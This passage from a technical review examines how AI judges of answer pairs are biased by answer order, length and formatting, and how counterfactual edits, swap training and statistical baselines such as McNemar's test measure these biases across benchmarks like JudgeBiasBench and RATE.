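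Flips are an imperfect measure of doubt, because a judge with a strong enough preference for a position will also flip on clear cases. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B flipped on three-quarters of MT-Bench pairs, and they can't all have been close. When it chose the same answer in both orders, it was right 88% of the time, compared with 81% after PA-GRPO. On JudgeBench, the corresponding figure went from 71% to 70% after EIS-GRPO. Agreement between the two orders is therefore no stronger evidence than it was before training, but it now covers many more pairs.

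Two judges can also be equally consistent for different reasons. These figures are for ReasoningJudgeBench. J4R is the judge trained with EIS-GRPO, and the others are general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025. The last two columns are calculations.

| Judge | Consistency | Right twice | Wrong twice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J4R | 81.0% | 45.0% | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| o4-mini | 82.9% | 69.4% | 13.5% | 78.0% |
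| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.9% | 58.5% | 14.4% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 45.3% | 28.2% | 58.5% |

J4R is almost as consistent as o4-mini but picks the wrong answer in both orders more than twice as often. DeepSeek-R1 flips more often than J4R but is far more accurate. GPT-4o is right in both orders as often as J4R, but where J4R picks the wrong answer in both orders, GPT-4o more often flips, which at least warns the user.

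### Publishing the pairs that flip

Recording a flip as a tie, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, makes it indistinguishable from a tie that the judge declared because it found the answers equally good. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the pairs whose verdicts flip as a separate result. In its benchmark, Lit2Test, four models each propose an experiment based on a group of four research papers and state in advance which outcome would prove the idea wrong. The 200 groups of papers and six pairings of models produce 1,200 pairs of proposals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges each pair in both orders.

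The judge named the same winner in both orders on 950 pairs. The other 250 count as order-sensitive, which includes ties in one or both orders as well as full reversals. Wang and colleagues leave these pairs out of the ranking and report them separately, arguing that averaging the two orders would hide that the judge could not decide. In one such pair, one proposal was a smaller, more practical experiment and the other had a firmer basis in the papers, and the winner depended on which came first.

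Order-sensitive verdicts are most common when the two models are closely matched. Of the 200 comparisons between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two strongest models in the benchmark, 72 are order-sensitive. For the two weakest, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the number is 61. When a strong model is compared with a weak one, it is between 16 and 39.

The way a judge settles unstable pairs can change the ranking. GPT-5.2 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 90 stable wins to 38, but if a judge settled all 72 unstable pairs in favour of Claude Sonnet 4.6, it would win 110 to 90. Wang and colleagues tested such assignments and found that they could swap the top two models or the bottom two, but could not move a weak model above a strong one. A judge that never flipped would pick a winner for each of the 72 pairs, and readers would not know how much of the ranking depended on them.

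### What decides a near-tie?

Once position no longer decides a close pair, something in the content part must decide it. That could be a surface feature or a small but real difference in quality. The PA-GRPO results on MT-Bench suggest that it is often a real difference in quality.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, provides the best available evidence on near-ties. Human annotators compared the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Both the annotators and the 12 AI judges could declare a tie, but the judges did so far less often. Where the annotator saw a tie and the judge named a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. If length made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. The observed rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, and was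 69.5% for overall quality. These figures average over both answer orders, so position does not explain the result.

Different judges also tend to break ties the same way. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges agreed with each other but not with the annotator. In 57% of those cases, the annotator called a tie and the judges all preferred the same answer. These five judges had almost no overall preference for either position, so their agreement probably comes from the text of the answers.

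This doesn't prove that the judges chose answers for their length. Longer answers often contain more, and the judges may have responded to a real advantage that the annotator missed, especially as only one person labelled each pair. The 12 judges are also general-purpose models, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of swap training. A direct test would take the pairs on which a judge flipped before training and measure how often the trained judge picks the longer answer. Before training, that share is exactly half, because each answer wins once in every flipped pair. If it rose well above the share of those pairs in which the longer answer is actually better, the judge would have replaced a position bias with a length bias.

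### Is the consistent judge still the better one?

A developer can accept all of this and still prefer the judge trained with PA-GRPO. It makes about half as many errors on MT-Bench as it did before training, and few users would give up that improvement for errors that are easier to spot.

The case for training is less clear for someone who already runs the judge in both orders and counts a flip as a tie, because training replaces ties with winners, some of them wrong. Suppose a correct winner earns 1 point, a tie earns nothing, and a wrong winner loses *k* points. Training with PA-GRPO raises the judge's score on MT-Bench as long as *k* is below 3.7, the rise in consistent accuracy divided by the rise in consistent error. For EIS-GRPO on JudgeBench, the limit is 1.7. For GRPO on duplicated data, it is 0.4, so that training lowers the score even if a wrong winner loses no more than a correct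 one earns. A fairly low limit is probably acceptable for a leaderboard, but someone who uses single verdicts to choose training data may want a higher one.

The user can also measure doubt by asking the judge the same question several times and seeing how often its verdicts differ. When Xu and colleagues took the majority of 30 verdicts from J4R instead of a single one, its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 56.9% to 64.9%. J4R's individual verdicts therefore still varied after training, and a close vote could serve as a warning.

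Resampling, like swapping the answers, cannot detect a firm preference for longer answers, and training for agreement may reduce the variation that resampling relies on. If a judge picks a given text with probability *q* in either order, two independent verdicts agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 50% when *q* is 0.5 and 82% when *q* is 0.9. A reward for agreement therefore encourages the judge to repeat its verdict when it sees the same order again, as well as after a swap. Counting split votes before and after training would measure this effect.

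The other way is to let the judge declare a tie. In the original MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues found that judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical. Ties are harder for judges to recognize when the answers differ but are about equally good. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, but three of the judges almost never declared a tie on the Yoruba comparisons, and their accuracy on those was 6%.

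Training can also make a judge less likely to give ties, even if it scores each answer separately and so never sees them in an order. The pointwise version of J1 works this way, and it can indicate uncertainty about a pair only by giving both answers the same score. On PPE Correctness, training cut these ties from 25.1% of pairs to 9.4%. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose by 10.9 points, but the share ranked wrongly also rose, from 32.0% to 36.8%.

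A developer could instead keep the untrained judge and run it in both orders alongside the trained one. If the untrained judge flipped on a pair, the trained judge's verdict on that pair would deserve less trust. This would be more useful for the judge behind J4R, which flipped on 31% of JudgeBench pairs before training, than for Llama-3.1-8B, which flipped on most MT-Bench pairs.

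## How can a judge be tested with changes other than order?

To find out whether a judge relies on length or style, a tester has to change that feature and see whether the verdict changes. This kind of edit is called a counterfactual perturbation. It changes one feature of an answer or prompt and should not affect quality.

### Why order is the easy case

Swapping two answers changes no text, so the better answer stays better. Editing an answer can change which one is better, so edits have to be checked. For example, to test whether a judge favours long answers to the question about floating ice, we could have a model lengthen the wrong answer, "Ice is colder than water, and cold things rise", by adding a sentence that repeats the same idea. But if the model adds that ice is less dense than water, the wrong answer now contains the right explanation, and the judge could switch to it for that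 reason rather than for its length.

Chen and colleagues point out that whether an edit is harmless depends on what the judge is assessing. Making a casual answer formal is harmless if the judge is checking claims against evidence, but not if it is assessing tone. The size of an edit doesn't show whether it is harmless. Changing one or two words can turn a claim about some cases into a claim about all of them, and a completely rewritten paragraph may still make the same claims.

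Some tests keep both answers the same but change the information the prompt gives about them. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labels two answers, for example as "HUMAN" and "UNKNOWN", then swaps the labels and measures the share of verdicts that change, called the verdict shift rate. The label may still be relevant to the verdict, though. Another of the paper's tests dates the answers to 2025 or 1950, and a sensible reader would trust a 1950 answer to a medical question less.

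| Change | What it alters | How to check that quality is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap | The places of the answers | No check needed |
| Claimed author, date or popularity | The prompt around the answers | Decide whether the claim is relevant to the question |
| Bullet points or bold type | The markup | Remove the markup and compare the words |
| Length, tone or confidence | The wording | Have a person or another model compare the answers |

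### A test in five steps

1. Choose pairs of answers with a reliable label for the better one. Without labels, the test can show that a verdict changed but not whether it got worse.
2. Edit one feature in the direction that would mislead a biased judge. For length, this means lengthening the worse answer or shortening the better one.
3. Check that the better answer is still better.
4. Show the judge the original pair and the edited pair, each in both orders, so that position bias neither adds to the effect of the edit nor hides it.
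5. Send the original prompt again without any change, to see how many verdicts vary by chance.

In existing data, surface features such as length and formatting often go together with quality, so a judge that follows them can often be right on unedited pairs. Editing the worse answer to have the feature breaks that link.

### JudgeBiasBench

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges this way using their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. An older benchmark, CALM, also covers 12. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built it by having a model modify the material according to set principles. Zhou, Huang and colleagues object that CALM measures only whether a verdict stays the same, so it cannot separate bias from ignorance. For example, a judge may accept 7 as the square root of 36 because it doesn't know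 the answer, not because a surface feature misled it.

For each bias, they drew 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of answer pairs in which people had marked the better one. Except in the length test, they left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. They then made these changes:

| Bias | Change |
|---|---|
| Length, appeals to authority, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery, emotional tone, concrete detail | Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrites both answers, weakening the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one |
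| Majority opinion | The prompt claims that most people prefer the worse answer |
| Apparent second thoughts | The better answer comes first, followed by "wait, wait, wait" and the worse answer |
| Position | The better answer moves from first to second place |
| Gender and race | A phrase such as "I am a woman" precedes the better answer |

For the rewritten answers and the gender and race tests, Zhou, Huang and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judge the edited pairs. They kept a pair only if the model still preferred the answer people had marked as better. Of 4,500 pairs, 3,004 passed. In one pair that failed, the user had written "I want to argue with you", and the formatting edit had turned the worse answer into a useful guide to debating.

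The filter probably removed some sound edits along with the faulty ones. In the gender and race tests, the edit added only a short phrase, yet Gemini-2.5-Pro rejected 376 of 1,000 pairs. A phrase that short is very unlikely to have changed which answer was better in so many pairs. Gemini-2.5-Pro may have disagreed with the human labels from the start, or the phrase may have influenced its judgment. In the second case, the filter discarded pairs that would have exposed the same bias in other judges.

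Two PhD students checked 100 of the remaining rewritten pairs. The edit had added the intended feature in 95 of them, and the better answer was still better in 97. Given the sample size, the true rate at which edits fail to keep the better answer better could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. That error is small compared with the verdict changes of a judge that changes a third of its verdicts, but not of one that changes a tenth. Formatting edits did worst, reversing which answer was better in 2 of 16 pairs.

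The rewriting and checking models both belong to the Gemini family, so they may miss the same errors. Chen and colleagues used separate model families for editing, checking and judging, and had human annotators decide which edits should change the verdict. Zhou, Huang and colleagues compared checkers from two families on their training pairs and found that a Qwen model agreed with GPT-4o on 83.7% of them. They take this as a sign that the choice of checker matters little. But GPT-4o had accepted 88% of the pairs, and if both models had accepted 88% at random, they would still have agreed on 79%.

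### Why the bias sensitivity rate needs a baseline

The benchmark's main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

bias sensitivity rate = (right before the edit and wrong after it) / (right before the edit)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 3,777 of the 4,504 original pairs correctly. After the edits, it got 384 of those (10.2%) wrong. But 291 other verdicts changed from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points, from 83.9% to 81.8%.

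The bias sensitivity rate excludes changes from wrong to right, so it can never be negative, and even an unbiased judge will have a positive rate if some of its verdicts vary by chance. If the edits had had no effect and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had changed 291 verdicts in each direction at random, its rate would still have been 7.7%.

McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance between the two directions is larger than chance would explain. It ignores the pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. If the edits favoured neither answer, each of the 675 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and we would expect about 337 in each direction. With *b* = 384 changes from right to wrong and *c* = 291 from wrong to right, the test statistic is

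(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (93 − 1)² / 675 = 12.5

The 1 corrects for counts being whole numbers. If both directions were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about once in 20 tests, and a value of 12.5 or more about 4 times in 10,000. The edits therefore pulled Claude 3.7 Sonnet towards the wrong answers, but much less than its bias sensitivity rate suggests.

The table compares it with two other judges. The published rates are weighted averages over the separate tests, so they can differ slightly from a ratio of the totals.

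| Judge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Bias sensitivity rate | Change in accuracy | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,087 | 118 | 35.2% | −21.5 points | *p* < 0.001 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 10.2% | −2.1 points | *p* < 0.001 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 288 | 243 | 11.4% | −1.5 points | *p* = 0.056 |

The Skywork model has a higher bias sensitivity rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.2% to 12.7%. Yet its changes are so nearly balanced that they could be due to chance. As a pointwise scorer, it gives practically the same score each time it is given the same text, so its 243 corrections must come from the edits rather than from random output. For instance, rewriting may have made some of the better answers clearer, or the model may score some of the added features lower. The filter could also have contributed,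 because it kept the edited pairs that a strong judge got right.

Scores can reveal effects too small to change a verdict. The Skywork model's average margin in favour of the better answer fell from 9.15 to 8.54 after the edits, which suggests they had a slight effect in the expected direction.

Pooling all 12 biases in McNemar's test can hide opposite preferences that cancel out, such as a liking for long answers and a dislike of flattery. An edit that really improves the worse answer also produces the same imbalance as a bias.

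### Testing in both directions

In the position test, the better answer always starts in first place and moves to second. The bias sensitivity rate counts judgments that change from right to wrong after the move, so it rises for a judge that prefers first place but not for one that prefers second place, whose judgments change from wrong to right.

The rate depends on which place the judge favours. In the earlier table of ten pairs, the judge was right in both orders on five pairs, chose the first place twice on three and chose the second place twice on one. With every better answer in first place, it is right on eight pairs, and three of those verdicts become wrong when the better answers move to second place. Its rate is therefore 3/8, or 37.5%. If all four flips favoured the second place instead, the judge would be right on the same five pairs before and after the move. Its rate would be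 zero, although its consistency would still be 60%. Claude-Haiku-4.5 was a judge of this kind on the summaries in *BayesJudge*, where almost all its flips favoured the second place.

The gender and race tests have the same weakness. The identity phrase always goes on the better answer, so the rate includes only verdicts that switch away from that answer. A judge that favoured answers with such a phrase would make fewer mistakes and look unbiased.

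In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) studied five judges of image editing, which see a picture before and after an edit, along with the editing instruction. (An MLLM is a language model that also accepts images.) In one test, they added a false claim to pairwise comparisons, saying that 90% of human evaluators preferred one of the candidates. The judges' agreement with people rose by 4.2 to 25.5 percentage points when the claim favoured the candidate people had preferred, and fell by 19.2 to 28.6 points when it favoured the other. If they had tested only the favourable version, the false claim would have seemed to improve the judges.

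### Repeated prompts and sham edits

Huang and colleagues also measured how often judges change their verdicts when given the same prompt again. Their least stable judge, Qwen3.5-plus, reversed 10.5% of its verdicts on a repeated prompt and 60.9% when the candidates were swapped. In a separate replication with another Qwen model, the figures were 1.2% and 45.5%. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of these judges' sensitivity to order.

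Repeating the prompt does not capture the side effects of editing, so Huang and colleagues added a sham edit. They saved each image again with light compression, which left it looking the same. The judges rated how well each edit followed the instruction on a scale from 1 to 10. When told that earlier reviewers had rated an edit very highly, Gemini 3.5 Flash changed its rating by an average of 1.85 points, up or down, and Kimi K2.5 by 0.52. But the sham edit alone moved Gemini's ratings by about 1.75 points and Kimi's by about 0.27. Averaging the changes with their signs, so that random rises and falls cancel, gives increases of 0.44 for Gemini and 0.34 for Kimi. The two judges were about equally suggestible, but Gemini's ratings were much noisier.

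With text, the matching control is to have the rewriting model reword an answer without changing the feature under test.

The model that checks quality also needs testing. Huang and colleagues undid the requested edit in some images, then asked the checking models whether anything had changed. When the edit was completely undone, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected it in 88 of 93 cases and GPT-4o-mini in 3, although GPT-4o-mini detected 83 of 93 blurred images. GPT-4o-mini had also passed at least 90% of the images with each ordinary cue, but that is weak evidence of quality because it usually missed the complete loss of the edit. A tester working with text could remove the correct reason from some of the better answers and see whether the checker flags the loss.

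### Effects that depend on the text

Even with a harmless edit and a sound baseline, a test's result may hold only for the texts it used. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, gave judges two versions of the same correct answer, one plain and one with a Markdown bullet in front. When answers were one or two words long, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the bulleted version 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish, but for Turkish answers of 16 words or more it did so 81% of the time. GLM-5.2 chose the bulleted version less often for long answers (65%) than for short ones (about 90%), while Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the plain version almost every time at either length.

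DeepSeek-V4-Flash would appear to favor or penalize bullets in the same test, depending on the length of the answers. The two versions always appeared in the same order, so part of each figure may reflect a preference for one position. Running both orders would have shown how much.

Ballı noticed the effect of length because of a fault in the experiment. A limit of five tokens (short pieces of text), intended for the judges' one-letter replies, had also cut off the wrong answers that DeepSeek generated in Turkish. This made GLM-5.2 falsely appear worse at judging Turkish, with a selection accuracy of 64% on Turkish pairs and 96% on English ones. The gap remained when the sample grew from 50 to 500 pairs, and a controlled experiment seemed to confirm it. Then Ballı read some of the generated answers. About 81% began with a cut-off phrase such as "of course", and 12% repeated the correct answer.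 With the limit corrected, GLM-5.2's accuracy rose to 100% on 80 pairs.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from every condition before calculating anything. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 3% are faulty, as the human check of JudgeBiasBench suggests for reversed pairs, the same chance requires reading 152. Reading 15 to 20 items can therefore expose a broken procedure but will probably miss rare bad edits.

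Edits that follow a fixed rule, such as replacing one number with another, are easier to check. Ballı planted 20 failed edits among 50 such items, and a simple before-and-after comparison of the text found all 20. The comparison shows whether the text was edited, but someone still has to decide whether the edit changed its quality.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that cancels many of the side effects of rewriting. It measures how much a reward model, a pointwise scorer used in training, responds to a feature such as length or a positive tone. A language model rewrites an answer to remove the feature, then rewrites the result to put the feature back. The method compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. If the rewriting model always corrects spelling, for example, both versions have correct spelling, so the correction cannot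 affect the comparison.

Let *r* be the score, *y*⁻ the rewrite without the feature and *y*⁻⁺ the second rewrite, which has it again. The effect of the feature is

*r*(*y*⁻⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)

For an answer that starts without the feature, the steps run in the opposite order and the effect is *r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁺⁻). RATE averages these differences over many answers.

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites shows no effect.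 Over the whole set, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the typing errors increased, but estimates from a single rewrite became less accurate.

A correlational test compares answers that already differ in a feature, such as reviews that begin with a vowel and reviews that don't. An interventional test such as RATE changes the feature itself. A correlational test takes less work because it needs no new text, but it mixes the effect of the feature with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. On several leading reward models, the correlational estimate for length was much larger than RATE's, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly a product of such comparisons. A correlational test can also underestimate an effect. Norman and colleagues reported tiny correlations between length and verdicts, which could hide a real preference for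 length if the longer answers in their data were worse in other respects.

RATE depends on two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must be the same whether the rewrite adds the feature or removes it, and they must add to the score separately, without changing how much the feature counts. Length may break the first assumption, since lengthening an answer can add information and shortening it can remove some. The second could also fail. In Ballı's results, how much bullets count for DeepSeek-V4-Flash depends on the answer's length, so a rewrite that adds bullets and also lengthens the answer changes their value. Reber and colleagues accept that the quality of a rewrite is ultimately a matter of judgment.

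Both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60 in total, and Reber and colleagues say the method extends easily to judges that compare two answers. A tester could show such a judge the two rewrites side by side, in both orders.

### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

A tester can edit only features that someone has thought of. *BIASSCOPE*, by Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), searches for others automatically. It starts with seven known biases and works in rounds:

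1. A second model, called the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each pair so that it displays one of the known biases.
2. The judge chooses an answer and explains its choice. When it is wrong, it has to explain its mistaken reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations and proposes new biases that could account for them, merging those that overlap.
4. For each proposal, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench to display the new bias. If the judge makes more errors than on the original pairs, the bias joins the list for the next round.

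Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models over up to four rounds. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source word for word. The number found also depends on how much data is used. For Mistral-7B, a single round found 12 biases with a quarter of a large dataset and 27 with all of it.

Many of these could be due to chance, because any increase in errors is enough to accept a proposal. If a harmless rewrite randomly changes a few verdicts in each direction, the error rate will rise about half the time. Applying McNemar's test to each proposal, correcting for the number of proposals, and retesting those that pass on new pairs would remove most of the chance results.

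Lai and colleagues did check two other explanations. One was that the rewriting had corrected the wrong answers. A separate model found that the two answers agreed in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones, so this happened rarely. The other was that the rewritten answers were simply longer, so they cut them back to their original length:

| Judge | Errors on original pairs | Errors after rewriting | Errors after cutting to length |
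|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 46.4% | 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7% | 54.7% | 36.1% |

Cutting the answers removes most of the increase in the error rate. The paper concludes that length is not the main cause because some of the increase remains, but the test does not settle how much of the effect was due to length. Cutting an answer may also remove the feature that the rewrite added, or leave the text unfinished and easier to reject.

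Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. From 6,200 rewritten pairs, they kept the 1,341 on which Qwen3-32B chose the wrong answer in both orders, an error that an order swap cannot detect. Human review reduced these to 1,178. Because the pairs were selected for this error, the benchmark is useful for comparing judges but not for estimating how common the error is.

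*Auditing the Judge* describes a method called HUB-J that combines both kinds of test. It first searches pairs on which a judge and people disagree for features that could explain the disagreements. This step is correlational, so a feature it finds may only accompany the real cause. HUB-J then takes pairs on which the judge and people agree, edits the feature and measures how the judge's decisions shift.

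### Comparing a judge before and after swap training

A developer has to run the same tests before and after swap training to learn how it affects other biases. Comparing the number of changed verdicts can be misleading, because a strong preference for one position can hide a preference for longer answers.

Suppose the better answer leads by *d* = 0.3 on the log-odds scale, and the untrained judge adds *p* = 1.0 to whichever answer comes first. It picks the first answer in both orders. Now an edit lengthens the worse answer, and the judge gives it 0.8 for the extra length, so *d* falls to −0.5. The position bonus is still larger than the lead, so neither verdict changes. If training reduces *p* to zero and leaves the length preference alone, the same edit turns two right verdicts into two wrong ones. Training would then seem to have caused the length bias, although the judge already had it.

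Measuring *d* directly from the log-odds in both orders avoids this problem, because the edit lowers *d* by 0.8 both before and after training. If a judge returns only labels, its probabilities can be estimated by repeating each prompt several times.

Training may also make a judge more decisive in general, which would enlarge every effect on this scale. A developer can allow for this by comparing the length effect with the effect of an edit that lowers quality, such as removing the correct reason from the better answer. If the two effects grow in proportion, length has not become more important relative to quality.

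The bias sensitivity rate is also hard to compare before and after training, because its denominator changes. A trained judge is usually right on more pairs, and the newly correct ones are often close calls that a small edit can reverse. The rate can therefore rise even if the judge responds to length exactly as before. Computing the rate over the same pairs before and after training, and counting changes in both directions, avoids this problem.

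A compact protocol could look like this:

1. **Judges.** Test the original model, a version trained on the same labelled pairs in one random order each, and the swap-trained version. The middle version shows which effects come from training in general.
2. **Pairs.** Use labelled pairs that no version has trained on, similar in length and difficulty to those the judge will meet in use. Include pairs on which the original model flips.
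3. **Edits.** For each feature, make one version that adds it to the worse answer and one that adds it to the better answer. Also make a sham rewrite that leaves the feature alone, and a version in which the better answer really gets worse.
4. **Checks.** Compare the text automatically where an edit follows a fixed rule. Otherwise use people, or a model from a different family than the editor and the judge, and try the checker on spoiled answers first. Read about 20 items from each condition.
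5. **Runs.** Show every version in both orders and repeat the original prompts. Use the same instructions throughout, including the same rule about ties.
6. **Results.** For each feature, report the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the consistent errors, and the change in *d* compared with the sham rewrite and with the real loss of quality.
7. **Held-out perturbations.** Keep some kinds of change out of training and out of every decision about when to stop it. For a judge trained only on swaps, length, style and claimed authorship are all held out. If a developer later trains the judge on length edits, length no longer counts.

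The number of pairs limits what such a test can detect. If an edit changes 15 verdicts out of 100, at least 12 of the 15 must change in the same direction to reach the usual 5% threshold in McNemar's test. Running both orders does not double the sample, because the two verdicts concern the same pair of answers.

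## Do judges that ignore order still favour length and style?

Many judges that ignore order still favour length and style. Some that hardly react to an order swap change a large share of their verdicts when an edit lengthens or reformats an answer. Almost all the evidence comes from comparing different judges, so it shows that a judge can be robust to order without being robust to length or style, but not that swap training creates or strengthens a bias towards long answers.

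### Pointwise scorers

A pointwise scorer rates each answer separately, so it already ignores answer order, which is what swap training tries to teach. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested seven of these scorers on JudgeBiasBench. The table gives each scorer's bias sensitivity rate (the share of right verdicts that became wrong after an edit) for length and for attractive formatting. The last column shows how much the scorer's average margin in favour of the better answer shrank across all the edits, not just these two.

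| Scorer | Accuracy before edits | Lost to length | Lost to formatting | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.3% | 12.5% | 22.2% | 8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 20.4% | 7% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 79.8% | 21.4% | 50.2% | 45% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 79.8% | 22.2% | 46.8% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM | 80.3% | 30.8% | 40.4% | 40% |
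| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM | 79.3% | 31.8% | 38.4% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM | 83.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% | 36% |

All seven scorers ignore order completely, and their accuracy before the edits differs by less than 4 percentage points, but the most length-sensitive one loses three times as many of its right verdicts to length as the least sensitive. Even two equally accurate scorers built on Llama 3.1 8B differ widely. After length edits, one loses 15.5% of its right verdicts and the other loses 38.2%. Zhou, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Skywork V2 scorers' larger and better-curated training data. The older Skywork scorer fits that explanation, since it loses more than twice as many verdicts to formatting as its successor on Llama 3.1.

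Faulty edits may explain some of these losses. The human check of the benchmark found no reversed pairs among 16 length edits and two among 16 formatting edits. With samples this small, the true share of reversed pairs could be as high as about 21% for length and 38% for formatting. The lowest rates in the table could therefore come largely from faulty edits, but the highest could not. The differences between scorers are more reliable than the rates because every scorer scored the same edits.

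### Pairwise judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues also tested 11 pairwise judges. Their position test detects only a preference for the answer shown first. The last column of the table is calculated by multiplying the judge's accuracy when the better answer came first by the share of those correct verdicts that stayed the same when that answer moved to second place.

| Judge | Lost to position | Lost to length | Lost to formatting | Right in both orders |
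|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 72% |
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 72% |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.9% | 61% |
| Auto-J-13B | 15.5% | 73.8% | 61.9% | 52% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 25.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.0% | 36.2% | 42.2% | 60% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 30.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 46% |
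| JudgeLM-7B | 31.5% | 59.1% | 35.9% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.8% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 39% |

An order swap would not separate the top three judges, because each is right in both orders on 72% of the pairs in the position test. But o4-mini lost 79 of its 259 correct verdicts to length edits, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 29 of 258. Formatting edits affected Claude more than o4-mini. Chance and the side effects of rewriting explain only a small part of o4-mini's losses to length. When the same rewriting model made answers sound more concrete, o4-mini lost just 5.6% of its correct verdicts.

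Auto-J-13B is the clearest case of a judge that handles position fairly well and length very badly. It judged 214 of the 291 length pairs correctly before the edits, but got 158 of those wrong afterwards. Even if the edits had corrected all 77 of its original mistakes, it would have been right on only 133 pairs, or 46%, which is worse than chance. According to the J4R paper, Auto-J's developers trained it on both orders, so we would expect this result if it had learned the symmetry and relied on length to choose a winner. The result does not show what Auto-J would have done without the swapped examples.

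JudgeLM's developers also trained on swapped copies, but JudgeLM-7B does not ignore order on these pairs, since changing the answers' positions overturned 31.5% of its right verdicts. Its accuracy before any edit is only 53.4%, so many of those right verdicts were probably lucky guesses, which change easily. Length still stands out, since rewriting that changed it overturned 59.1% of the right verdicts, while the six other kinds of rewriting each overturned between 24% and 39%.

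Zhou, Huang and colleagues conclude that models fine-tuned as judges are more sensitive to surface features than general-purpose models prompted to judge. They suggest that current fine-tuning may encourage judges to rely on superficial correlations. Size and age could also explain the difference, since the four fine-tuned judges have between 7 and 13 billion parameters and two of them date from 2023.

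The table is also evidence against a general trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. Judges that lose fewer verdicts to position tend to lose fewer to length, with a rank correlation of 0.64 across the 11 judges and 0.81 without Auto-J. Stronger models probably do better on both tests. The correlation between position and formatting is 0.34, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few judges. The swap is still not a good substitute for a length test, because Kimi-K2-Instruct loses almost three times as many verdicts to position as o4-mini but fewer than half as many to length.

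### Turning answers into lists

HUB-J, the method from *Auditing the Judge*, adds results for other kinds of rewriting. Its developers, from Microsoft and Yonsei University, used 1,830 disagreements between people and judges to find features worth testing. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, these were the average shares of verdicts that reversed when they edited five of those features:

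| Rewrite | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts when answers were rewritten as comprehensive lists. In a separate test on held-out cases, it reversed 36.6% when the length changed.

The narrative rewrite is a rough control. If rewriting had the same side effects in every style, they would account for at most 7.9 of the 28.6 percentage points for lists. A reversal is also stronger evidence of bias here than in an unlabelled test, because the judge had first agreed with the human verdict. But a comprehensive list may cover more than the original answer, which could give a human reader good reason to change sides too.

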